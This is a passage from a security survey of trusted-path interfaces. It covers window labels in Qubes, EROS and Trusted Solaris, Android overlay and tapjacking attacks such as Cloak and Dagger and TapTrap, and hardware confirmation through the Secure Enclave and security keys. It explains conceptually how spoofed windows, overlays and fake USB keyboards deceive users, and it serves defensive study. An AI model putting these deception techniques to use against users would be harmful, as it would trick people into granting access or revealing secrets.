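Gummadi and colleagues assumed that the owners of infected computers would not build their own input hardware. That assumption does not hold for an attacker who can plug in a device. A USB device reports its own type, and the computer normally relies on that report. At the 2014 Black Hat conference, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that an attacker could reprogram an ordinary memory stick to identify itself as a keyboard and type commands.

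Those keystrokes enter at the first stage, so they count as physical input under every mark in the table, and NAB's attester would also accept them as physical. An operating system can require the user's approval before it accepts a new device, as recent Mac laptops do, or accept only models on a list. But a malicious device can copy the description of a permitted model, and a user who thinks they are connecting a memory stick may well approve it.

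An origin mark can show which wire or function delivered an input, but not whether a person meant it. Someone using a physical mouse may give an answer they did not intend if a false pointer misleads them, a risk that worried Microsoft's designers in early versions of Vista. Someone who dictates "yes" or uses an on-screen keyboard may mean their answer, although the system marks the input as synthetic.

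## Labelling windows so that their owner cannot be forged

Ctrl+Alt+Del and the secure desktop protect users only while they log in or answer a prompt. Users then return to a desktop where many programs share the screen, and any of them may ask for a password. A window label, a mark the window server draws to show who owns a window, can protect the rest of the session. Depending on the system, the owner may be a program, a virtual machine or everything at one secrecy level.

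### What the window server has to control

An application can draw anything inside its own window, so the label has to go somewhere the application cannot draw. Designers have used a border around each window, a strip of the screen reserved for the system, or both. Filyanov, Nas and colleagues write in *On the Usability of Secure GUIs* that most proposals for secure graphical interfaces include a reserved area showing which application has the keyboard focus.

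The server also has to control the stacking order, or a program could place its own window over the strip or over another window's border. It has to restrict full-screen mode, which leaves no room for a border or a strip. It also has to decide which window receives keyboard input and make the label match, because a correct label doesn't help if the keystrokes go to a different window.

### Why X11 could not support reliable labels

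X11 left nearly all of this to the applications. Its designers aimed "to specify mechanism, not policy". Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues (2004) quoted that line in *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* as a summary of the problem. By default, any program connected to an X11 server can monitor the keyboard, copy the contents of other programs' windows, move or cover those windows, and inject input into them. When a program requests the clipboard's contents, the server cannot determine whether the user chose to paste.

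Borders are no safer, because the window manager that draws them is just another program connected to the server. An application can also set the override-redirect flag, which makes the window manager leave a window alone. Menus and tooltips need this flag, but any program can use it to create a window without a border and place it anywhere on the screen.

Developers later added access controls to the X server. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2007) proposed storing a security label with each window for the window manager to read and display. But clipboards, drag-and-drop and window managers all need access to other programs' windows, so the rules need exceptions, and the window manager has to be part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

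### A strip that no window can cover

The compartmented-mode workstation, a computer for intelligence analysts, displayed windows at several secrecy levels on one screen. The research organisation MITRE set out the security requirements and built a prototype to show that a workstation could meet them and still be useful (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990, *Compartmented mode workstation*).

Trusted Solaris, a later commercial system, reserved a "trusted stripe" at the bottom of the screen that other windows could not move or cover, according to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide*. The stripe showed the secrecy label of the active window, and a symbol appeared at its left end whenever the user was interacting with the TCB. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* describes a flag that marked trusted path windows, such as the stripe and the login window, and kept them on top of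 other windows.

In the successor, Solaris Trusted Extensions, the strip displays the words "Trusted Path" while the user changes a password. A program can draw the trusted symbol inside its own window but not in the strip, so Oracle's claim that nobody can forge the symbol is true only of its position. Users have to look for the symbol in the strip and ignore it anywhere else.

Users should tell the administrator if the strip is missing, or if it is visible on the login or lock screen, where it does not belong. A program imitating the lock screen could not cover the strip, so a strip visible there would reveal the imitation.

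The strip takes up space throughout the session, describes only one window at a time and may be far from where the user is looking. Trusted Extensions therefore repeats the labels elsewhere. Oracle's *Trusted Extensions User's Guide* (2014) lists a stripe above each title bar, a colour in the window list and a menu command that reports the label of whatever is under the pointer.

Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) reported that one Air Force program had deployed 350 to 400 of these workstations. But Shapiro and colleagues pointed out that the workstations' designers gave essentially no attention to hostile programs within a single compartment. If a malicious program and a password manager run at the same level, they have the same label, so the user cannot tell from the strip which of them is asking for a password.

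### Trusted X: one X server for each secrecy level

Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) designed the Trusted X prototype, or TX, to meet the architectural requirements of the Orange Book's B3 grade, a higher grade than the workstations on sale were designed to meet. B3 requires a TCB small and simple enough to examine closely. An ordinary X server was much too large, so TX kept most of X outside the TCB. It ran a separate copy of the ordinary X functions for each secrecy level and surrounded the copies with a small amount of trusted code. A flaw in one copy would expose only the windows at that level.

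TX needed an extra set of X functions for every level in use, and programs at the same level still shared one. The work also uncovered design flaws in X that nobody could fix without breaking existing applications. TX was still a prototype when Jeremy Epstein looked back on it in *Fifteen Years after TX* (2006), but Qubes OS soon used separate X servers in much the same way.

### EROS: making the real border stand out

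Shapiro and colleagues wrote a new window server for the research operating system EROS rather than building on X. In EROS, a program can use a file or service only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants access.

A program can copy any label the server draws around a window and display it inside its own window. Dimming the windows that lack focus does not solve the problem by itself, because a program can draw a false window inside its real one and darken the rest of its own picture so that the false window seems to be in front.

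The EROS server dims the windows without focus and gives the focused window a bright border. The program in this example can darken everything inside its window but not the border outside it, so the user would see a bright border around a window that seems to be in the background. The designers chose a bright colour because people notice dimming less on dark colours. The server also reserves a band at the bottom of the screen for labels.

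When a trusted program has the focus, the server covers every other window with translucent red and marks the band. Only logins and prompts for passwords or cryptographic key passphrases need this treatment. A "Save As" dialog doesn't, because only the genuine dialog program holds the capability for the user's files. An application that imitates the dialog gains no access, just as malware gains nothing when someone clicks Yes on a fake UAC consent prompt.

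The server also requires evidence that the user wants to paste. It recognises keystrokes such as Ctrl+V itself. For a "Paste" item in a menu, the application marks the item's position with an invisible window, and the server displays a special pointer there. The server accepts a click only if that pointer has been visible for a minimum time, so a program cannot put the invisible window under the mouse just as the user clicks.

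The server had fewer than 4,500 lines of code. Shapiro and colleagues called this a tenth the size of Trusted X, although it is nearer a seventh of the 30,000 lines they gave as Trusted X's target. They saved most of the code by having each application draw its own picture in memory it shared with the server. The server only had to copy rectangles to the screen and draw rectangles of solid colour. It had one built-in font for title bars, so applications could not alter a title's appearance by changing the font.

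In exchange, every application needed its own drawing code, and existing programs had to be adapted. The developers were still adapting a common graphics toolkit in 2004. A hostile program could also open windows until the server ran out of memory, because the prototype did not yet limit their number. The only usability test was a drawing by one developer's four-year-old son, and the developers described the result as inconclusive.

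### Nitpicker: labels on request

Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth reduced the server further in *A Nitpicker's Guide to a Minimal-Complexity Secure GUI* (2005). Nitpicker had about 1,500 lines of code. Like the EROS server, it left drawing to the applications and, unlike it, title bars and window handling too. It could display ordinary X11 programs by treating a whole X server as one of its clients.

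Applications drew their own title bars, so users could not rely on anything in them. Nitpicker therefore had an "X-ray" mode, which the user turned on with a key that the server never passed to applications. In this mode, Nitpicker dimmed the windows that lacked focus and wrote the owner's name over each window, in a spot that no other window covered.

An application could draw a false name beforehand, but it could not respond to a key it never received. However, a user who does not think to press the key gets no label. All the programs behind one X server also appear under the same name, so Nitpicker's label does not show which of them drew a window.

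### Qubes OS: a coloured border for each virtual machine

Qubes OS applies window labels to ordinary Linux and Windows software. It divides a user's work among virtual machines called qubes, so that somebody might have one for their job and another for casual browsing. A trusted part of the system called dom0 manages them. Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization* explains how a window gets its label:

1. When the user creates a qube, they give it a name and a colour.
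2. A program in the qube opens a window on the qube's own X server, which draws into memory instead of on the screen.
3. Software in the qube reports the new window to a display service in dom0.
4. The service opens a matching window on the real screen and fills it with the qube's picture, after confirming that the memory belongs to that qube.
5. The window manager in dom0 draws a frame in the qube's colour and starts the title with the qube's name in square brackets.
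6. The service sends keystrokes and mouse movements only to the qube whose window has the focus.

The program chooses the rest of the title. If a program in a qube called "untrusted" names its window "[work] Password", the title bar shows "[untrusted] [work] Password".

X11 programs inside a qube can simulate input with the XTEST extension, but this affects only that qube's virtual keyboard. Copying text between qubes requires Ctrl+Shift+C in one and Ctrl+Shift+V in the other. The display service intercepts both combinations, so no qube can trigger the transfer.

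The main drawback is that each running qube needs its own operating system, which takes up memory and disk space. Programs inside one qube also remain as exposed to one another as on any X11 desktop. To keep a password manager safe from a browser, the user has to put them in different qubes.

The current documentation still describes a display based on X11, but since version 4.1 an administrator can move the display out of dom0 into a separate GUI qube. The older method of sharing pictures required permission to read any virtual machine's memory, which would be dangerous to give to anything except dom0. With the newer method, each qube grants access to particular pages of its memory. For now, this requires an extra copy of the pictures, which slows the display.

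Moving the display from dom0 to a GUI qube keeps a large body of graphics code out of the most powerful part of the system. The GUI qube is still part of the TCB because it draws the labels and receives every keystroke. Dom0 still handles the display by default, and Qubes OS's *GUI domain* lists several unresolved problems with using a GUI qube instead, including that users cannot update dom0 from it.

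### A false window, border included

Suppose a user reads work email in a blue qube called "work" and browses the web in a red one called "untrusted". To steal the passphrase for the user's email key, a malicious program in the red qube draws a passphrase box inside its own window. The box looks exactly like one from the work qube, with a blue frame and "[work]" in the title.

The user sees a blue box inside a larger red frame whose title starts with "[untrusted]". The box could be a copy drawn by the browser or a genuine work window lying on top of it, and the two would look much the same. Qubes OS's *Screenshots* suggests dragging the box to an empty part of the desktop. A genuine window will move there, but a copy cannot leave the red frame because it is only part of the browser's picture. The user can also press a key that spreads all the open windows across the screen, which would show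 a genuine work window separately from the browser but leave a copy inside it.

According to the Qubes OS project, this attack would be very hard in practice because the program does not know the exact style of the window decorations. Users should not rely on this, since an attacker can guess that they have kept the default style.

The program has other ways to display the box:

| What the program opens | What Qubes adds | What gives it away |
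|---|---|---|
| A picture of a window inside its own window | A red frame and the qube's name around the whole window | The picture cannot leave the red frame |
| A separate window with a blue frame painted along its edge | A red frame and the qube's name outside the blue frame | The window has two frames, and the outer one is red |
| A window of the type used for menus | A red frame two pixels wide, without a title | A thin red line surrounds the blue frame |
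| A full-screen window, if the user has allowed it | Nothing | The picture does not respond properly to keys that dom0 handles |

Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 072* (2021) describes a flaw that the third method exposed. In Qubes, the window manager draws the frames of ordinary windows, while the display service draws those of menus and other windows with the override-redirect flag. A malicious qube could change the flag after a window had appeared. The display service then treated the window as ordinary and left the frame to the window manager, which still treated the window as a menu and drew no frame. Since the window had no outer frame, the malicious qube could paint one in any colour.

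A missing frame is particularly misleading in Qubes, because only the windows of dom0 and the GUI qube should have no coloured frame. A window that lost its frame could therefore pass for part of the trusted system. The same flaw let such a window bypass a rule that stops menu-type windows from covering more than 90 per cent of the screen, so it could also cover the desktop's own panels.

Another route used a child window, which is embedded in another window. The display service drew a frame around the parent but not the child, so the child could cover the parent's frame with a different colour. After the fix, a qube can change the override-redirect flag only while a window is invisible and has no children. The display service can still remove the flag from an oversized window, but it first hides the window, then displays it as an ordinary one.

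### Full-screen mode removes the evidence

The worked example depends on the user seeing the outer frame. If the red qube could fill the screen, it could draw an entire desktop, with a taskbar, a blue work window and a red browser window behind it, and draw the frames around both windows itself. The attack could begin with an ordinary full-screen film. When the film ended, the user could not tell whether the program had given up the screen or started imitating the desktop.

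Qubes blocks full-screen requests from qubes by default. According to Qubes OS's *How to enter fullscreen mode*, a video that requests full screen gets a large window instead, and its red frame and the desktop's top bar stay visible. The user can expand the window fully by pressing Alt+F11 or using the title-bar menu, both of which belong to the trusted window manager.

Qubes OS considers it safe to let users expand a window to full screen because a qube cannot enter full-screen mode on its own. But once the user has expanded a window, the program inside controls every pixel on the screen. If the user clicks an "exit full screen" button that the program drew, the program can show a picture of the desktop instead of exiting. Leaving with Alt+F11, the same keys used to enter, avoids this because the window manager handles that shortcut.

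A user who finds the default too restrictive can let a particular qube, or all of them, enter full-screen mode on request. With no label left on the screen, the user has to press an attention key to check what is displayed before typing anything secret. Alt+Tab works because dom0 handles it and the qube never receives it, so a program drawing a false desktop would not know when to imitate the response. On the KDE desktop, the keys that show all open windows or all virtual desktops also work.

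Web browsers have the same problem with websites. Chromium's *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ* acknowledges that giving a site the whole display can leave users unsure whether they are in full-screen mode, and that malicious sites take advantage of this without needing a bug. Chromium therefore treats most reports of full-screen faults as low-severity. Chrome gives sites the whole screen and tries to make users aware of it, while Qubes withholds it unless the user allows it.

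### What Wayland isolates and what it leaves unlabelled

Wayland gives the compositor most of the control that a label requires. A program normally receives only its own input and cannot read other programs' windows. It has no access to its window's position on the screen, so it cannot place a window over another program's border. It can request the full screen, but the compositor can refuse. Programs written for the older X11 system run through a compatibility server called Xwayland, and those sharing a server can still read each other's input and windows.

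However, Wayland does not require the compositor to show who owns a window. On the GNOME desktop, programs usually draw their own title bars, so they supply everything inside the window's edge. Where the compositor draws the title bar, the program still supplies the title and the identifier that desktops use to choose an icon, so it can claim to be the password manager in both.

An additional protocol, security-context, lets a sandbox, such as the one that the Linux packaging system Flatpak provides, attach an identity to a program's connection before the program starts using it. The compositor can then identify which sandboxed program owns each window. It would still have to display that identity somewhere the program cannot draw, and refuse full-screen requests that would hide it, as Qubes does by default.

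### Limits of a correct label

A label identifies a window's owner but not its purpose. If someone opens a phishing page in their work qube, the page appears in a genuine blue frame. The frame also stays blue after an attacker takes over the work qube, because the window still belongs to that qube.

Labels also become less distinct as the number of owners grows. Qubes comes with eight colours, so anyone with more than eight qubes has to reuse some. Users can still tell two blue qubes apart by the name in the title bar, but the thin frame around a menu has no name. Labelling individual programs would need far more names and colours than most people could remember.

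Like earlier defences such as the terminal bell, a label protects only users who check it before they type. The secure desktop interrupts the user, but a red frame does not stop anyone from typing a work passphrase into the window it surrounds.

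## Protecting permission prompts on phones

A phone app usually fills the screen, which leaves no room for a coloured frame or a strip naming the app. Android and iOS focus instead on protecting individual decisions. An app that wants to use the camera or the user's location must request access from the operating system, which then shows the user a prompt that it draws itself.

### From an app's request to the user's answer

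The exchange is much the same on both systems:

1. The app calls a system function to request access, for example to the camera.
2. The system checks whether the user has already decided. If so, it usually applies that decision without asking again.
3. Otherwise, it draws a dialog over the app, with its own question and buttons.
4. The user taps a button, and the tap goes to the system.
5. The system records the answer and checks it whenever the app tries to use the camera.

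Like a fake UAC consent prompt, a perfect copy of the permission dialog gives the app that drew it no access, because the user's tap goes to the app instead of the system.

iOS and Android differ most in what can appear on top of a permission prompt. According to Codename One, which makes tools for building phone apps, iOS does not let one app draw a window over another, while Android allows it within limits.

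| | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the prompt | A system component | The system |
| What the app supplies | Its name | Its name and a purpose string, a short explanation of why it wants access |
| What other apps can place above it | Nothing, if the system's defences work | Nothing |

The purpose string appears inside the genuine dialog, so users see a reason when they decide. But the developer writes it, and a false reason looks as official as a true one. An Android app has to give its reasons on its own screen before the prompt appears.

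Neither phone has an attention key for checking a prompt or a reserved strip that shows which program drew it. The home gesture always reaches the system, but it takes the user away from the prompt. Users must rely instead on the fact that only a genuine prompt can grant access. They can also look for the icon that appears at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone, and withdraw permissions later in the settings. These remedies come too late for a photograph an app has already taken, and they don't protect against a false password box.

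The main threat to a phone prompt is therefore that a user answers a genuine one without seeing it properly.

### Why Android allows overlays

An overlay is a window that one application draws on top of another. Messaging apps use overlays for floating chat icons, and music players use them for controls that stay visible while the user does something else. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,455 top apps on Google's Play Store and found that 454 requested the overlay permission.

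Since Android 6, users have had to grant this permission explicitly, according to Google's Android Developers site. But Fratantonio and colleagues found that the Play Store granted it automatically to the apps it installed. As they understood it, Google did this because another prompt would interfere too much with apps that hundreds of millions of people used.

An overlay can let touches pass through to whatever is underneath. In an attack called tapjacking, a malicious app covers a permission prompt with a picture of a game, so that a user who taps "Play" presses "Allow". The overlay can also leave the real button visible and cover only the question above it.

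Android limited the attack by making each overlay either receive a touch or pass it on, never both. An app that passed a touch to a hidden prompt could not detect where the user had tapped, so it could not time the next step of the deception.

### Cloak and Dagger

Fratantonio and colleagues got around this limit by combining overlays with Android's accessibility service, which lets an app read other apps' screens and press their buttons. An app with only overlays could change what the user saw but had trouble responding convincingly. The accessibility service let an app press buttons, but the user would see the results unless an overlay hid them. An app with both could operate the phone while showing the user a false screen.

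The user had to turn on the accessibility service by hand. To protect that step, Android set the obscured flag on any touch that had passed through another app's window and rejected flagged touches on "OK".

The flag applied only to the point the user touched. The researchers argued that checking the whole button would not have helped either, because an overlay could cover everything except the button. The user would then press a genuine, fully visible "OK" without seeing the warning it belonged to. A malicious app could also use the flag to work out which keys someone pressed on the on-screen keyboard.

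The researchers tested the attacks on 20 people from the institution where they ran the study. They told participants that the purpose was to check whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant did two tasks twice, once with an attack and once without, in random order.

In the first task, participants tapped three buttons in a tutorial and watched a video of about 20 seconds. During the attack, the three taps turned on the accessibility service. While the video played, the app installed a second malicious app and gave it every permission. In the second task, participants logged in to Facebook with a test account, and fake boxes placed over the real ones captured the password.

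None of the participants suspected an attack. Two noticed visual glitches during the Facebook login, and the researchers traced these to bugs in their prototype. Even after learning that the app was malicious, and with the phone in their hands, participants could not work out what it had done. Only two knew what the overlay permission allowed, and only five could correctly describe the accessibility service.

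The sample was small, but unlike ordinary users, the participants were looking for differences and could compare the attack with a normal run.

The researchers' website, *Cloak & Dagger*, reported in June 2017 that all the attacks still worked on Android 5.1.1, 6.0.1 and 7.1.2. Google had partly fixed version 7.1.2 by hiding overlays while the phone showed an app's list of permissions. The fix did not cover the separate settings for overlays and accessibility, so an attacker could still start there. Google marked some of the reported bugs as ones it would not fix. It said it had updated its malware scanner, Play Protect, to block such apps and had built further protections into the next version of Android.

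Android 8 introduced a type of overlay that sits below the keyboard and the status bar, the row of icons at the top of the screen. Apps written for Android 8 or later have to use it.

### Refusing touches and hiding overlays

Android's oldest defence against overlays is to refuse touches that pass through another window. Developers can turn on this filter for any button in their own apps, and it works when an overlay covers the spot the user touches. The Android Developers site warns that there is no default protection when an overlay covers only the area around that spot. In that case, developers' code has to check a second flag and discard the touch if it is set.

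Android 12 stopped leaving the first case to developers. Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* lists the blocking of touches through unsafe overlays as enabled for all apps. The rule depends on how opaque the overlays are, according to comments in e Foundation's copy of Android's source code. If one app has two overlays with opacities *a* and *b* above the same point, their combined opacity is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The touch gets through only if the combined opacity is 0.8 or less. Two overlays at 0.5 give 0.75, so the touch gets through, but a third raises the combined opacity to 0.875, and Android drops the touch. It also writes a message to the system log so that developers can find out why a button has stopped responding.

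The rule broke some legitimate apps. Rufino wrote in the code change *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE* that a phone manufacturer had escalated the problem. As the title indicates, Android now caps the opacity of overlays that let touches through. The apps work again, but the screen beneath their overlays shows through faintly.

Hiding overlays is a stronger defence because it works whatever their shape or opacity. Android's own permission dialog does this, and since Android 12 other apps can too while they show a sensitive screen, such as a payment confirmation.

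Attackers have also covered screens without the overlay permission. Up to Android 10, an app in the background could display a toast, normally a brief notification, and make it look like anything. Android 11 blocked this for apps written for that version, but until Android 12 an app could still queue many toasts while it was open, and they would keep appearing after the user left it.

An app can also open another app's screen and partly cover it with one of its own. Android Developers calls this an "activity sandwich" (an activity is a single screen of an Android app). The general advice about partial covering also applies to this case.

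### Limiting accessibility services

Google restricted accessibility services later and more gradually, because some people cannot use a phone without them. Esper, a device-management company, describes an early barrier called restricted settings, which made it harder to give accessibility access to apps from outside an app store. Users could lift the restriction from the app's information page, and malware could avoid it if another app installed the malware the way an app store would.

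Developers can now also mark a button or text box in their own apps as sensitive, so that the only accessibility services able to read or press it are those that declare themselves accessibility tools. The Android Developers Blog (2025) presented this setting, `accessibilityDataSensitive`, as a new defence in Android 16, but Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* dates it to Android 14. Turning on the touch filter often turns on this setting too. Fratantonio and colleagues proposed a similar mark for security-sensitive buttons in 2017.

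The setting depends on which apps developers label as accessibility tools. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves the label for services designed to help people with disabilities, but this Play Store policy does not bind developers who distribute malware elsewhere.

In Android 17, an optional set of stricter defences called Advanced Protection Mode stops certain kinds of apps from using the accessibility service at all, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026). TechNadu's *Android 17 Restricts Accessibility API to Prevent Malware from Requesting Excessive Permissions* reports that only verified accessibility tools can still read the screen. Some legitimate apps will lose features. Of the 24 top apps that Fratantonio and colleagues found using the service in 2017, none was purely for people with disabilities, and most were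 security apps, such as password managers and antivirus programs.

### TapTrap: hiding a prompt without an overlay

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around the overlay defences by using the animations Android plays when it switches screens. A malicious app, which needs no permissions, opens another screen, such as a permission prompt, with an animation that keeps that screen almost transparent. The user still sees the malicious app, but the other screen is in front and receives the taps. Hiding overlays does not stop the attack because nothing covers the prompt.

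TU Wien's *The Tap Trap* describes how researchers demonstrated the attack with a game in which players tapped bugs on the screen. The game placed a bug wherever the attack required a tap on the hidden screen, and it obtained permissions such as camera access without players noticing. Each of the 20 participants missed at least one version of the attack, but some may have noticed others, so the result is weaker than the one for Cloak and Dagger.

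Beer and colleagues also examined 99,705 apps from the Play Store. They found none that used the attack, but 76.3 per cent were vulnerable to it, meaning that a malicious app could open one of their screens invisibly and direct the user's taps there. A malicious app could use the same technique to open a web page inside a browser and trick the user into giving the site a permission.

Firefox fixed the problem in version 136, according to Beer and colleagues' notes on the flaw, and TU Wien reported that Chrome and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had also fixed it. Android 15 was still vulnerable in June 2025, according to ScienceBlog. The researchers had proposed that Android block touches while a screen is nearly transparent and limit how far an animation can zoom in. They had also found that animations could last six seconds instead of the intended three, which doubled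 the time available for the attack. Google declined to fix this, saying it did not affect the platform's security.

Android has probably fixed the main vulnerability since then. The December 2025 security bulletin from the Android Open Source Project (2025) lists two relevant flaws in Android 13 to 16. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025) attributes the first to an insecure default in the code that handles screen transitions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025) places the second in the same file and says it could lead users to grant permissions unknowingly. None of these entries mentions TapTrap, but the affected code and the effect match that attack. Phones with a security patch level of 1 December 2025 or later should have both fixes. On phones with an earlier patch level, users can turn off animations in the accessibility settings.

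Other tapjacking flaws have appeared since. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48634* (March 2026) describes one in Android's window manager caused by a missing permission check.

### Making the button itself the permission

All these defences protect a prompt that interrupts the user. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed removing the interruption. Someone who presses a camera button in a chat app has already shown that they want to take a picture, so a second question adds little and teaches people to dismiss prompts. The difficulty is that the system cannot trust a button that the app drew. In their design, the system owns the button and the app only chooses where to put it:

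1. The app asks the system to place a camera button at a certain position on its screen.
2. A trusted component called a resource monitor, which alone controls the camera, draws the button. The app cannot read or change the button's pixels.
3. The system activates the button once it has checked that the user can see it.
4. The user presses the button, and the system confirms that the press came from a physical device.
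5. The resource monitor takes one picture and gives it to the app.

The app receives the picture instead of control of the camera, so it cannot save the permission and take a different picture later. For longer tasks, such as recording a video, the user presses once to start access and again to stop it.

In the third step, the system must confirm that the button is opaque and that nothing covers it. If anything covers even a corner, the system turns the button grey and ignores presses. The button must also have been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, a requirement similar to the minimum time that EROS set for its paste pointer. On a computer with a mouse, the system draws the pointer over the button, which prevents the false-pointer trick that worried Microsoft's designers.

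The system must also identify which app the user means to authorise. An advertisement inside a news app could display a location button that seems to belong to the news app. By default, therefore, only the outermost app can include these buttons, although it can allow content embedded in it to include them too.

These checks would stop TapTrap, because a nearly transparent button would never become active. An overlay that covered only the area around the button would still work if the button had no label. The button therefore has to show what it grants, and the system has to limit how far developers can restyle it. Roesner and colleagues suggested a fixed set of colours and sizes, with human review of anything more unusual.

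The researchers built the design into a research operating system and checked it against known browser flaws. By their analysis, it would have prevented 36 of 44 flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox that concerned access to users' devices and data. They also examined 100 popular Android apps and judged that only five needed permanent access to any such resource. In a survey of 186 people, most thought apps should not be able to use the camera, send text messages or read their location before the user pressed the relevant button.

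A dishonest app can still give the button a false meaning. The researchers gave the example of a noughts and crosses game that used location buttons as the circles. They argued that prompts are vulnerable to the same trickery and that such an app would clearly be malicious, which would expose its maker to legal action. Like other prompts that reject synthetic input, the design also needs an exception for assistive software.

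A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, supported the basic idea. It concluded that separate dialogs might be unnecessary for resources that apps use mostly in response to a user's action, but that background access should need its own authorisation, perhaps when the app starts.

### System-owned buttons in current phones and browsers

Apple has adopted system-drawn permission buttons for a few tasks. Since iOS 15, apps have been able to include a button that shares the user's location for one session. The first press brings up a confirmation, but later presses do not. A similar button, added in iOS 16, lets an app read the clipboard without a prompt.

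Pickers work on the same principle, because the user grants access to an item by choosing it. TechNadu describes a contact picker in Android 17 that gives an app only the details it needs, such as phone numbers, instead of the whole address book.

Google began testing a `<permission>` button element in Chrome in 2024. A website could place the button on a page, but Chrome wrote its label, restricted its styling, and ignored clicks if something covered the button or it had only just appeared. Google then moved to separate elements for different permissions, starting with `<geolocation>` in Chrome 144, released in January 2026.

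Chrome's version does less than Roesner and colleagues proposed. If the site does not yet have permission, pressing the button opens the browser's usual prompt, which the user must still answer. The click shows that the user wanted to be asked, so a site cannot surprise them with the prompt, but protecting their answer still depends on the prompt itself.

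## Moving the path into hardware

Every design described so far depends on the kernel, except Not-a-Bot's attester, which ran beneath the operating system. An attacker who controls the kernel can read keystrokes before Winlogon receives them, draw over the secure desktop and label a synthetic click as physical. To survive such an attack, a trusted path needs something outside the kernel to control the display, the input or both while the user decides.

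Someone must also be able to confirm that this protection was working. A remote server can do this by checking a signature made with a key that only protected hardware can use. People cannot check signatures themselves, so they need either a physical part that software cannot imitate, such as a button or a light, or a second device that checks the signature for them.

No design can prevent a compromised kernel from blocking the exchange before it starts or dropping the answer on its way to the server, so hardware can at most guarantee that nobody forges an approval.

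### A wire from the button to the Secure Enclave

Apple protects the input half of the trusted path with a physical line from a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that handles keys and biometric checks. According to Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave*, the line bypasses the operating system and the main processor, so even software running in the kernel cannot fake a press. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) contrasts this with an on-screen confirm button, which is only as secure as the operating system that draws it.

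The feature is available on the iPhone X and later, recent iPads, Macs with Apple's own chips, nearly every Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user double-presses the side button. On devices with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan itself counts as the gesture.

A purchase in an app shows what the press does:

1. The app asks iOS to open the Apple Pay sheet, which shows the card, the amount and the payee.
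2. The user double-presses the side button and authenticates with Face ID or a passcode. The Secure Enclave receives the press over the physical line.
3. The Secure Enclave sends signed data to the Secure Element, the chip that holds the payment credentials. According to Apple, this data covers the type of authentication and the type of transaction, such as contactless or in-app.
4. The Secure Element combines the transaction details with a number for use only once, which comes from Apple's servers, and produces an encrypted payment credential. The credential includes a one-time code.
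5. Apple's servers check the number and re-encrypt the credential for the merchant. The merchant checks the amount, and the card issuer checks the one-time code.

The two chips have no direct connection, so iOS relays their messages. It cannot forge them because the chips encrypt and authenticate every message with a key they have shared since manufacture. The chips also reject replayed messages.

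Apple's guide lists two uses for the gesture: authorising Apple Pay transactions and completing the pairing of a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac. The press doesn't specify which operation the user is approving. It confirms whatever request the interface is showing at that moment, and that interface is part of iOS.

Secure intent protects the input half of the trusted path, but the operating system still controls what the user sees. An attacker who controls the kernel could in principle display a small payment to a café, submit a large one to someone else, and wait for the user to press the button. Apple's documents don't describe a physical link for the payment sheet like the one that protects the button.

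The formal evaluations do not resolve this question. Apple's (2023) security specification for Apple Pay on one iPhone model requires the phone to display the payment details before the user shows intent to pay, and to keep them unaltered on the way to the Secure Element. But it excludes the iOS kernel from the product under evaluation, and Apple (2025) likewise excludes the Apple Watch kernel. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, has certified Apple Pay on a newer phone at EAL2+, slightly above the second-lowest of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels (*Strong Customer Authentication for Apple Pay on iPhone 16 Pro*, 2025).

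With Express Transit turned on, a traveller can pay at a station gate without pressing a button, scanning their face or entering a passcode. The phone automatically turns this on for the first payment card the user adds, if the card supports it.

### What a security key's touch proves

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that signs login requests from websites. Most models require a touch before signing. Software on the computer cannot produce the touch, so an intruder who has taken over the machine remotely cannot use the key unless someone touches it.

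A security key provides almost no trusted output to the user. A typical model has one light, which blinks when the key is waiting for a touch. The website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the key signs a hash of both. This defeats ordinary phishing, because a signature made for a false site does not work on the real one, but it relies on the browser to report the address correctly.

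Suppose malware controls the computer and the user is about to log in to their email. The malware instead sends the key a request to sign a login to their bank. The light blinks as the user expects, they touch the key, and the bank receives a valid signature. The touch proves that somebody was present, but the key cannot show them which request they are approving. The same limit applies if a person uses such a key to approve an AI agent's actions.

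### Tying an approval to the amount and the payee

European payment law addresses this gap with a rule called dynamic linking. Apple's 2023 specification restates it in four parts:

- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to both.
- The code that the payment provider accepts must match the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.

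A security-key touch at login fails the first two parts, since one login can precede any number of payments. Signing the transaction instead of the login satisfies the second part, because the code no longer matches the transaction if malware changes the amount after the user approves it.

The first part is harder to satisfy, because a correct signature is useless if malware changed the amount before the user approved it but still displayed the original figure. The display therefore needs as much protection as the key. Some banks give customers a card reader that shows the payment details on its own screen and then produces the code. The reader runs no other applications, so malware on the customer's computer cannot draw on its screen.

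A phone can do the same job for a purchase that begins on a computer. Ata Distance's *iOS 18 Apple Pay* (2024) describes how a browser displays a code, the user scans it with an iPhone, and the payment sheet appears on the phone. If malware on the computer substitutes a code for a different purchase, the phone shows the details of that purchase and the user may notice. This removes the computer from the TCB but leaves the phone's operating system in it.

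A separate screen also helps only if the user reads it and knows what it should show. Someone who copies an account number from a forged invoice will see the same number on the card reader and approve it.

### Android Protected Confirmation

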